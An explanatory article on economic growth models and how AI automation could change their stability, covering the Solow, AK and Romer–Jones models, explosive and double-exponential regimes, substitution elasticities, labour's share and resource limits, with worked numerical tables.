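# Stability of feedback-driven economic growth models under AI automation

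## What does it mean for a growth model to explode, settle or collapse?

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over years or decades. Output, written Y, is everything the economy produces in a year. Statisticians measure it as gross domestic product for a country, or gross world product for the whole world. Most growth models contain a feedback loop. People invest part of output in machines, buildings or research, these raise output, and the larger output pays for more of them.

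Whether such a loop dies down, runs at an even pace or speeds up depends on a few numbers in the equations. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to growth theory because it could change those numbers. An economy can turn income into machines but has no comparable way to turn income into workers. Economists call an input accumulable if investing output makes it grow. Each job that passes from people to machines makes production rely more on accumulable inputs, which strengthens the loop.

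### The Solow model and why it comes to rest

The usual starting point is the model the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. It uses a production function, a rule that gives output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, equipment), labour L (workers) and technology A (the know-how that determines how much given machines and workers can produce). A common form is Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α), where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent.

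*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives dK/dt = sY − δK as the standard equation for capital. Here dK/dt is the yearly change in capital K, s is the share of output Y that people save and invest, and δ is depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose labour and technology both stay at 1, α is one third, people save 24 percent of output, and 6 percent of capital wears out each year. Output is then the cube root of capital.

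| Capital | Output | Investment | Wear | Net change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | +0.18 |
| 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | +0.16 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.72 | 1.62 | −0.90 |

Going from 1 to 8 units of capital multiplies wear by eight but only doubles output, and therefore investment, because capital has diminishing returns. With a fixed number of workers, each further machine adds less to output since, as Davidson explains, the workers eventually become fully occupied with the machines they already run. Capital therefore settles at 8 units, whether it starts above or below that level. Doubling the saving rate to 48 percent only raises the level at which growth stops, to about 22.6 units of capital and 2.83 of output.

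Loop strength is the percentage change that comes back after a one percent change has gone once around the loop. For example, one percent more capital gives a third of a percent more output, and therefore a third of a percent more investment, which can maintain only a third of a percent more capital. The loop strength is one third, so the next rounds add a ninth and then a twenty-seventh of a percent, and the effect fades out. At a loop strength of one, the effect would not fade.

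Long-run growth in Solow's model has to come from outside the loop. If the number of workers grows by 1 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, output growth settles at 3 percent and growth in output per worker at 2 percent. This is a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate. The model does not explain the growth rates of workers and technology, so its user has to supply them.

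In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) argues that Solow in effect built steady growth into the model, and shows what happens when output instead feeds every input, including technology. Many people can use the same idea at once, so doubling workers and machines doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. If all inputs and output start at 1 and each input reaches 2 after a generation, output is 4. That pays for four times as much investment, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Output grew by a factor of four and then by a factor of nine. The example overstates growth because it ignores that new ideas get harder to find, but it shows where acceleration can come from.

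### Complements, substitutes and tasks

How far machines alone can sustain growth depends on how well they replace people. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. Delivery vans and drivers have a low elasticity because a firm with one driver gains little from a second van, however cheap vans become. Warehouse robots and the people who fetch goods from the same shelves have a high elasticity, so a modest fall in the price of robots may shift much of the work to them. Inputs are complements when ε is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

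The consequences are large once one input becomes abundant. The table shows output as capital grows and labour stays at 1, using a production function that weights the two equally: Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

| Capital | Output, ε = 0.5 | Output, ε = 1 | Output, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With complements, output cannot rise above 2 however many machines are added, because labour is the bottleneck. With substitutes, output eventually grows almost as fast as capital, and diminishing returns become much weaker. The middle column is the limiting case of the equation above as ε approaches one, and has the same form as the production function in the Solow example, with α equal to one half. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023)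 put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one. Their central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

A single elasticity for the whole economy can't capture differences between jobs, since machines may replace people completely in one and hardly at all in another. Task-based models therefore split production into many tasks, each performed by people or machines. Automation is a rise in f, the share of tasks that machines perform. The elasticity in these models measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is low, an essential task that stays slow and expensive, known as a weak link, limits total output however abundant the others become. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, credit a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues with showing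 that weak links can keep growth modest even when automation is nearly complete.

### One loop, three regimes

Models with several inputs seldom have a solution that fits on one line. But Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, shows that as such a model nears an explosion, each exploding input comes to follow an equation with only one variable. That makes the following loop worth knowing well:

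dy/dt = c·y^(1+x)

Here y may stand for output or technology, and c is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing the yearly addition to y by y gives the growth rate, c·y^x, and the sign of x determines how that rate changes as y grows. If x is negative, y keeps rising but its growth rate falls. If x is zero, the growth rate is constant and y grows exponentially. If x is positive, the growth rate rises with y, and this feedback takes y to infinity at a finite date. A one percent rise in y raises the yearly addition to y by 1 + x percent, so the loop strength is 1 + x, which equals the threshold of one when x = 0.

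An exploding model reaches infinite size after 1/(x × initial growth rate) years. With x = 0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. The next table compares this case with the other two regimes, all starting from a size of 1 and growth of 2 percent a year.

| Year | x = −0.5: growth, size | x = 0: growth, size | x = 0.5: growth, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%, 1 | 2%, 1 | 2%, 1 |
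| 50 | 1.3%, 2.3 | 2%, 2.7 | 4%, 4 |
| 90 | 1.1%, 3.6 | 2%, 6.0 | 20%, 100 |
| 99 | 1.0%, 4.0 | 2%, 7.2 | 200%, 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.0%, 4.0 | 2%, 7.4 | infinite |

In the right-hand column, the growth rate takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. It stays below 3 percent for the first 33 years, so people living through those decades would see an ordinary economy with slightly rising growth. The value x = 0.5 is close to the exponent of 0.55 that Roodman got by fitting a version of this equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE, though growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the fitted model predicts.

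This equation misses a narrow range of cases between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dy/dt = y·log(y), in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This double-exponential growth is faster than any exponential, but y stays finite at every date. A growth rate that starts at 2 percent and doubles every 50 years matches the explosive example at the start and in year 50. In year 25 the two rates are 2.8 and 2.7 percent, so it could hardly be distinguished from the explosive example even with 50 years of good data. In year 100 the doubling rate is 8 percent, while the explosive rate is infinite.

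Authors use "explosive" in two senses. In the strict sense, used from here on, the growth rate keeps rising until the model reaches infinity at a finite date. In the other sense, growth only has to pass a threshold, which Davidson sets at 30 percent a year for gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure but measure from the highest level in any previous year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. An economy growing at a constant 40 percent a year is explosive by the 30 percent standard but never reaches infinity. The x = 0.5 economy explodes in the strict sense from the first day but would not pass 30 percent annual growth until year 93.

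### Stable in which sense?

"Stable" also covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others. Most commonly, a path is called stable if the economy returns to it after a disturbance. The resting point of the Solow example is stable in this sense. If some capital is destroyed, investment exceeds depreciation until capital returns to 8, at a speed that depends on α and the depreciation rate.

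In the one-variable loop, the effect of losing a tenth of y in year 0 depends on the regime. If x = −0.5, growth rises to 2.1 percent, and the gap between y and its old path shrinks from 10 percent to 5 percent over a century. If x = 0, growth stays at 2 percent and y remains a tenth below its old path permanently. If x = 0.5, growth falls to 1.9 percent, the gap widens, and y reaches infinity five years later than it would have without the loss.

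The exponential case shows why a bounded growth rate is a separate property. Growth there never runs away, and yet the economy does not find its way back to the old path. (Bounded need not mean low, either.)

A loop with positive x can also have an unstable resting point. Roodman adds depreciation to the equation and finds a threshold size at which new investment exactly replaces wear. An economy that starts above the threshold explodes, and one that starts below it decays towards zero. With x = 0.5, c = 0.03 and depreciation of 1 percent, an economy of size 1 grows at 2 percent and the threshold is one ninth, so the economy would have to lose almost nine tenths of its size before it began to decline. Near the threshold, a small difference in starting values can change the outcome. In Roodman's simulation of an economy with four inputs, starting the scarce ones at 0.03117 led to an explosion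 after many centuries, while starting them at 0.03107 led to a permanent poverty trap.

The outcome can also be sensitive to the model's parameters, which nobody knows exactly. In the Solow example, raising α from 0.33 to 0.35 only moves resting output from about 2 to 2.1. The explosive loop is much more sensitive. With 2 percent initial growth, it reaches infinity in 83 years if x = 0.6, 125 years if x = 0.4, and 5,000 years if x = 0.01, but never if x = −0.01. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge because it requires x to be exactly zero. Ord objects that this argument assumes the equation has a power-law form, and that its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

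### Collapse, and the meaning of infinity

Collapse is a lasting fall in output. It does not include slower growth or a recession from which the economy recovers. Wages and consumption can fall while output rises, so a fall in either is not in itself a collapse.

The Solow example shows why consumption matters as well as output. At a saving rate of 24 percent, people consume 1.52 of an output of 2. If they save 48 percent, output rises by 41 percent in the long run, to 2.83, but consumption is permanently lower, at 1.47.

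Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. If output rises from 2 to 3 while that share drops from two thirds to a quarter, total wages fall from 1.33 to 0.75. Trammell and Korinek describe one way this might happen, in which more efficient robots draw capital away from the equipment that makes workers productive.

An explosion can also lead to a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated take-off exhausted them and output plunged. He treats this result as indicating only the direction of the effect, because the people in the model never change their behaviour as resources run low.

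An infinite value requires the same caution. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an explosive curve to about 2,000 years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the actual population began to fall below the curve around 1993. The curve had described the past well and its equation contained no error, but it left out factors that later became important, above all falling birth rates.

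Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the date at which a model reaches infinity as a sign of an approaching change of regime, not as an event that will itself occur. Ord similarly holds that the model may fit well over a huge range of sizes but must fail before the date it gives. We can often identify what would stop growth from reaching infinity. For example, the equation assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove that in a loop where AI improves AI, any fixed delay before improvements come into use, however short, replaces the infinity with double-exponential growth.

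## Why has growth stayed steady without AI?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a rate that doubles income every 35 years. According to Davidson, the Great Depression of the 1930s is the only real exception to this trend, though growth in England and in Western Europe as a whole has been less steady. Over the same period, population, schooling and above all the number of researchers grew enormously. These are all likely causes of growth, so it is puzzling that the growth rate hardly changed.

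### Harrod, Domar and Solow's reply

The earliest modern growth model could produce steady growth only by luck. Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 assumed that each unit of yearly output needs a fixed amount of capital, v. If people save a share s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output can both grow at a yearly rate of s/v − δ. For example, if s is 24 percent, δ is 6 percent and v is 3, the growth rate is 2 percent.

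The model does not tie this figure to the growth of the workforce. If the workforce grows by 3 percent a year, a quarter of workers have no machine after 30 years, because firms cannot spread the same machines across more workers. If it grows by only 1 percent a year, a rising number of machines stand idle.

Harrod also pointed to an instability in investment, which moves the economy away from its steady path when demand growth departs from 2 percent. If demand grows faster, firms run short of machines and order more, which pushes demand up again. If demand grows more slowly, firms cancel orders and demand weakens further.

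Solow replied that v can change. Firms that cannot find workers use more machines per worker, each extra machine adds less output, and capital growth slows until it matches the growth of the workforce. In the example, v settles at 0.24/(0.03 + 0.06), or about 2.7, if the workforce grows by 3 percent, and at about 3.4 if it grows by 1 percent. Diminishing returns remove the mismatch between machines and workers, but income per person then keeps growing only if technology improves, and Solow's model takes the steady advance of technology over 150 years as given.

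### Models that need an exponent of exactly one

In the 1980s economists began to explain the source of growth within their models. The simplest of these is the AK model, Y = A × K, where A is a constant and K includes skills and know-how as well as machines. Capital in this broad sense has no diminishing returns, so the loop from output to investment and back has a strength of exactly one before wear. Growth equals sA − δ. If A is one third and saving and wear are the same as before, growth is again 2 percent, and raising the saving rate from 24 to 30 percent permanently lifts it to 4 percent.

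The weakness is that the exponent on K must be exactly one. The table shows how fast capital grows if the exponent is slightly lower or higher.

| Exponent on K | Start | After 50 years | After 150 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2% | 1.6% | 1.1% | Growth stops at about 315 times the initial capital |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% forever |
| 1.05 | 2% | 2.5% | 3.9% | Infinite in year 462 |

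If the combined exponent on machines, skills and know-how had been 0.95 or 1.05 instead of one, the growth rate would have nearly halved or nearly doubled, respectively, over the period for which we have good American data. This is the knife-edge problem again, also called the linearity critique because an exponent of one makes the equation linear. It is hard to see what would keep the exponent at exactly one.

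Paul Romer's model of 1990 explains technology as the product of deliberate research. It rests on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, which economists call nonrivalry. His model is a special case of a more general idea equation:

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

Here S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how fast research gets harder as technology advances. Romer's case is λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate of technology is θ × S. The exponent on A is then also exactly one. With a constant number of researchers, growth fades if β is even slightly positive and explodes if it is slightly negative.

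Romer's equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers should double growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that evidence from the industrialized countries contradicts this, because their research effort had risen steeply without a similar rise in growth.

### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

Jones's solution was to let β be positive. Dividing the idea equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

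g_A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

This rate stays constant only if S^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at the rate g_S, then S^λ grows at λ × g_S, while A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_S = r × g_S

The long-run growth rate of technology equals the return to research times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The economy converges to this rate on its own. If technology grows faster, research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows, so progress slows; if technology grows more slowly, the reverse happens and progress speeds up. This holds for any positive β, so the idea equation no longer needs a knife-edge condition. Economists call such growth semi-endogenous because research produces it, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

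One exponent must still equal one, because population has to grow exponentially. This at least has a natural explanation, since births tend to be proportional to the number of parents, but that doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue.

In this model, a research subsidy raises growth only temporarily. Suppose r is 0.32 and the subsidy doubles the number of researchers once, after which their number grows as before. Growth jumps, then fades back to its old rate, leaving technology 25 percent above its old path. In *Growth*, a review of such models, Jones (1998) traces this to nonrivalry, which generally makes the size of the population affect either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. Population size affects the growth rate in Romer's model and the level of income in Jones's.

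If knowledge also goes out of date, the economy may not return to its steady path. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a model that moves in discrete periods. They prove that the economy converges from any starting point if existing knowledge on balance helps research and returns diminish strongly enough. That balance includes the larger research budgets that knowledge brings by raising output. But if knowledge hinders research strongly enough, the economy can overshoot. New ideas become so hard to find that they no longer replace obsolete ones, knowledge drops below its path, discovery becomes easy again, and the cycle repeats.

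Le Van and colleagues present the parameters behind their complex cycles as a stress test, not as a description of any real economy. A rough calculation supports that caution. It uses the simplest version of the model, without research budgets, and assumes that each year technology grows by 1.4 percent and 5 percent of knowledge becomes obsolete. The steady path then becomes unstable only when β exceeds about 32 if periods last one year, or about 2.7 if they last 20 years. Cycles of this kind are therefore a serious possibility only if research responds to the state of knowledge with a lag of decades.

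### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

The standard empirical estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If Romer were right, this ratio would be constant.

In the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure technology in the United States as a whole by total factor productivity (TFP), which captures the output growth that additional machines and workers do not account for. They calculate the "effective" number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the average earnings of highly educated men. They report that this number rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity, meaning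 TFP growth per effective researcher, fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in the number of researchers, and the slight decline in TFP growth accounts for the rest.

On a steady path, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. The working paper puts it at 3.4 for the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the later estimate of 3.1, which assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), so r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32. If λ is 3/4 instead, β becomes 2.4 and r is 0.31. The ratio hardly changes because only r can be inferred from steady growth, not how much of the diminishing return comes from duplication and how much from ideas getting harder.

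With researchers growing by 4.3 percent a year, an r of 0.32 implies TFP growth of 1.4 percent. Higher productivity also pays for more capital, so if α is one third, income per person grows one and a half times as fast, at about 2.1 percent. That is the growth rate we set out to explain, but the match is not an independent test, since β was fitted to the same growth. (The estimate also depends on the definition of technology. If A multiplies labour alone, as in the Solow production function, the same data give an r of about 0.48.)

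Better evidence comes from narrower areas, where researchers can match an outcome more closely to the work that produced it. The ranges below come from two versions of the calculation for each crop, and r is calculated assuming no duplication.

| Area | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
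| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Sales of listed firms, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though doubling their density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 7 percent a year, which is small relative to the 35 percent yearly growth in density. The fall was still fast because research effort grew quickly, and effort may have grown because so many industries wanted better chips.

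The r of 5 may overstate the return to the industry's own research, though, because the method credits all of an industry's progress to research in that industry. Chip makers also benefit from advances in physics, materials and software. If half of the gain in density came from such outside work, the return to the industry's own research would be 2.5. The figure for the whole economy includes spillovers between American industries but leaves out research abroad. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the links between research sectors explicitly. The r for AI software matters greatly to whether acceleration could sustain itself, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that good estimates are difficult to obtain.

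Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the working paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of benchmark makes little difference for the whole economy. The absolute gain per researcher varies with A^(1−β), so at β = 3.1 it falls by about three quarters each time TFP doubles. The objection has more force for chips, where β is 0.2 and the absolute gain per researcher rises.

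Another explanation of the same data is that a larger market brings more varieties of product, each of which needs its own research, as Young (1995) argued in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. Total research could then rise without raising growth, even if research on each product were as productive as ever. The results for chips, crops and firms count against this. Bloom and colleagues followed 469 firms over three decades and found that research productivity fell by an average factor of 9.2 and was roughly constant in only about 4 percent of firms. They leave open the possibility that established firms now spend more on defending their market position. If so, part of the measured decline would reflect how firms use their researchers rather than how hard ideas are to find.

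Jones attributes the past century's steady growth partly to luck. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year while the American population grew by about 1 percent, which was possible only because a rising share of resources went into research. That share cannot rise forever. If growth in research effort slowed to 1 percent a year, income growth would eventually fall to about half a percent. If the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth would drop from 1.4 to 0.4 percent within 50 years. Davidson therefore considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

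### When more output meant more people

Growth of two percent a year is recent. Davidson cites estimates of gross world product in which yearly growth first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

The same idea equation can produce this acceleration if population depends on output. In a farming economy near subsistence, better technology feeds more people, some of whom have new ideas. Suppose land is fixed and has a share of one quarter, meaning that 1 percent more land would raise output by 0.25 percent. If people and capital both grow in step with output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 4 percent more output and people. The number of people who might have ideas is then proportional to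 A^4, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(4λ−β), so x in the one-variable loop equals 4λ − β. Growth accelerates if x is positive, which requires r to exceed land's share.

With λ = 1 and the modern β of 3.1, x is 0.9 and the economy explodes. With a land share of one third, x is −0.1 and growth slows. We have no strong reason to think that a β measured in twentieth-century America applied to ancient farmers, so we can't use this calculation to determine whether their economy would have exploded or slowed.

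Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) considers the simple case in which research does not get harder. The population growth rate should then be proportional to population, and Kremer found that estimates going back to one million BCE broadly fit this until recent times. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This comparison does not rely on ancient growth rates, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

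Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits the historical record with separate periods of steady growth based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. On this reading, the growth rate made a few large jumps and need not have accelerated continuously.

From about 1880, rising output no longer led to more people in the richest countries, because parents had fewer children as incomes rose (the demographic transition). Output still funded more machines and research. In Davidson's account, capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating and settled at a rate set by the balance between the growing number of researchers and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This account is appealing because a single equation for idea production covers both the earlier acceleration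 and the century of steady growth that followed.

The main objection is that the early data are poor. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BCE range from about 1 million to 10 million. If population reached 200 million by the year 1, average growth was 0.053 percent a year on the low estimate and 0.030 percent on the high one, a large difference for a theory about changes in growth rates. Output figures are weaker still, because historians often have to combine uncertain population estimates with an assumed income near subsistence. Fitting a smooth curve to such data cannot rule out Hanson's jumps, or a single industrial revolution with separate causes. The acceleration of the last 300 years is much better documented and appears in income per person in the United States, England and France. It shows that growth can speed up a great deal, but it does not establish that population was the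 cause.

### Machines in place of people

The demographic transition broke the feedback loop because people with higher incomes do not choose to have more children, but firms with higher incomes can buy more machines. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, the S in Jones's equation would again grow with output, and Davidson argues that we should then expect growth to accelerate by default, as it did before 1880. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* also lists AI that augments or replaces researchers among the forces that could offset a slowdown, along with untapped talent in China and India and among women.

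The new loop could also run much faster than the old one. A human population rarely grows by more than 3 or 4 percent a year, and a worker takes two decades to raise, whereas the stock of machines can grow as fast as factories can build them. The loop doesn't have to pass through research either. Trammell and Korinek point out that once production is fully automated, machines can replicate themselves, which removes the shortage of workers that stops growth in Solow's model.

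## What happens when machines can do all the work of production?

Suppose machines can do every job in production, while technology improves at a rate set outside the model, as in Solow's. Higher output does not speed up research here, so any change in growth has to come from machines making more machines.

### Output in proportion to machines

Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case, in which a machine can replace any worker:

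Y = A × K + B × L

A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital, and B is the yearly output of one worker. Because these machines need no workers to run them, they don't have the diminishing returns of capital in Solow's model, and the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. Once machines produce most of the output, output is nearly proportional to capital, and both grow at a rate of about s × A − δ a year.

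If a unit of capital produces its own value each year (A = 1), people save 24 percent of output, and 6 percent of capital wears out each year, the economy grows 18 percent a year without any improvement in technology. If A also rises by 2 percent a year, growth becomes double-exponential, with the annual rate reaching 42 percent after 35 years and 91 percent after 70.

Growth depends heavily on the starting value of A. If A starts at one third, the same rates of saving and wear give growth of only 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the chips to run an AI worker with the computing power of a human brain cost about $15,000. At that cost, an economy in their model that saves a fifth of its output would grow by about 30 percent a year before wear. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, which they do not rule out, the model gives 6 percent, though chips are also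 getting cheaper.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such results have the same knife-edge problem as the AK model. An exponent of exactly one is easier to justify here than it was in the 1980s, because if machines are the only input, a second set of identical factories should double output. But the second set also needs land and materials, so the true exponent is probably a little lower. With an exponent of 0.95 and fixed technology, growth in the example starts at 18 percent, is still 11 percent after 50 years, and stops only once capital has grown about a trillionfold. The objection is therefore right about the very long run but matters much less for the first few decades.

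### Labour's share falls, but wages may rise

Workers still produce B each, so their total income stays constant while machine output grows. If machines produce half of all output at first and their output grows at 18 percent a year, labour's share falls from 50 percent to 14 percent in ten years and to less than 3 percent in twenty.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same end point from a model with many kinds of work, each of which computers can do with a finite amount of computing power. If only people did a task essential to growth, that task would limit output as computing power grew, so computers eventually take over all essential work. Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, with each person counted as the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero because computing power has other valuable uses, but nobody earns more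 than the cost of the computation that would do the same work.

The decline in labour's share could begin slowly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 would be equivalent to about 10 million people if AI software were as efficient as the brain. They report that this stock has doubled roughly every ten months. If it keeps doubling at that rate while the population stays at 8 billion, Restrepo's formula gives labour 99.9 percent of income at the start, half after eight years, and 0.1 percent after sixteen. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing power will keep growing at this rate. The yearly gain in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although gains in the graphics chips that run AI have lasted longer.

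Wages can rise even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. The next table uses the production function from the first section with ε = 2 and adds the wage of the single unit of labour.

| Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 2.75 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 25 | 1% |

The wage rises fiftyfold because people remain slightly different from machines and become very scarce relative to them. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, the wage would stay at 0.5. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. Newcomers with the same skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up, while newcomers with different skills raise existing workers' total earnings, though some of those workers may lose.

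Wages can nevertheless fall if investors move capital from workers' equipment into robots, as mentioned in the first section. In Trammell and Korinek's example, investors do this until robots and equipment earn the same return. The wage is then proportional to B × A^(−α/(1−α)), where A is the efficiency of robots, B is the level of the technology that workers use, and α is the exponent on equipment. If α is one third, doubling A alone lowers wages by 29 percent, and wages rise only if B grows more than half as fast as A.

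In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) model an economy with an unlimited number of goods and occupations, where people can move to jobs that machines have not yet reached. They prove that all wages grow without limit if the cost of retraining is bounded and there is always some occupation in which people are hard enough to replace. Labour's share of income still goes to zero unless richer households keep shifting their spending towards the goods that people make. Such a shift is possible, but it would have to keep pace with automation forever.

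### Land, energy and minerals

Machines that need no workers still need space, power and metals. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can also stand in for these inputs. Let "land" mean everything whose supply is fixed, and suppose that it always earns the same share of income, 1 − α, while capital earns α:

Y = A × K^α × land^(1−α)

Here A is general technology again. Since land does not grow, output growth equals technology growth plus α times capital growth. On a balanced growth path capital grows as fast as output, so

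g_Y = g_A + α × g_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A / (1 − α)

The division adds up the rounds of the investment loop: technology that is 1 percent better raises output by 1 percent at once, by a further α percent through the extra capital this pays for, then by α² percent, and so on. With technology growth of 1 percent a year, the formula gives:

| Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.5% |
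| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 100% |

The first row describes an economy like today's, with a constant number of workers, who count as a fixed input. Full automation moves labour's share of income to capital. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, which would leave capital with at least 95 percent. Land turns double-exponential growth back into exponential growth, but they regard that as a technicality when growth is 20 percent a year.

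However, the long-run rate is a poor guide to the first decades, because returns diminish so little that growth moves towards 20 percent very slowly. The following figures assume a capital share of 95 percent and the same rates of saving and wear as before.

| Yearly output per unit of capital at the start | Growth at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3% | 7% | 11% |
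| 1 | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 41% | 28% | 24% |

For anyone alive at the time of automation, the price and productivity of the machines would matter more than the share of land.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* contains a precursor of this argument. Its model gives growth of 4.3 percent a year before machines can replace people and 45 percent afterwards. Hanson calls the assumptions conservative, and in one respect they are, since fixed inputs keep 23 percent of the weight in production. But the jump comes entirely from the assumption that computer prices halve every two years. If those prices stopped falling, the same formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3 percent, after automation as well.

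Land makes the outlook for wages worse. In Hanson's model, wages fall as fast as computer prices unless customers place a special value on human service. In Trammell and Korinek's version, wages fall towards zero if only machines improve and they substitute perfectly for workers, because the growing number of machines leaves workers less land. If substitution is imperfect and land has a 5 percent share, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution, ε, is below 20. People who own capital could grow richer in either case.

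### When a resource has no substitute

If land's share of income is constant, the elasticity of substitution between capital and land is exactly one, and more capital can always make up for a shortage of land. If the elasticity is lower, land and capital are complements, and output has a ceiling however many machines there are. That ceiling varies enormously with the elasticity, even if resources start with the same 5 percent of income.

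| Elasticity between capital and resources | Highest possible output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 |

Growth can then continue only as fast as people learn to get more from each unit of the resource. If that efficiency improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1 percent. The same rate of progress gives 20 percent growth in the constant-share case.

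The resource share of income is low and, according to Trammell and Korinek, not appreciably rising. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a fixed resource, the share would double each time output doubled. This seems to be evidence against resources being strong complements to other inputs. But mines and power stations have also expanded, and technology may have raised the productivity of resources just fast enough to hide the shortage, a possibility Trammell and Korinek take seriously. Studies of energy often find an elasticity far below one over short periods and a much higher one over long periods, since a firm cannot run its present furnace on half the power but can eventually replace it. An economy that doubled every three years would leave little time for such replacement, so the short-run figures may be more relevant.

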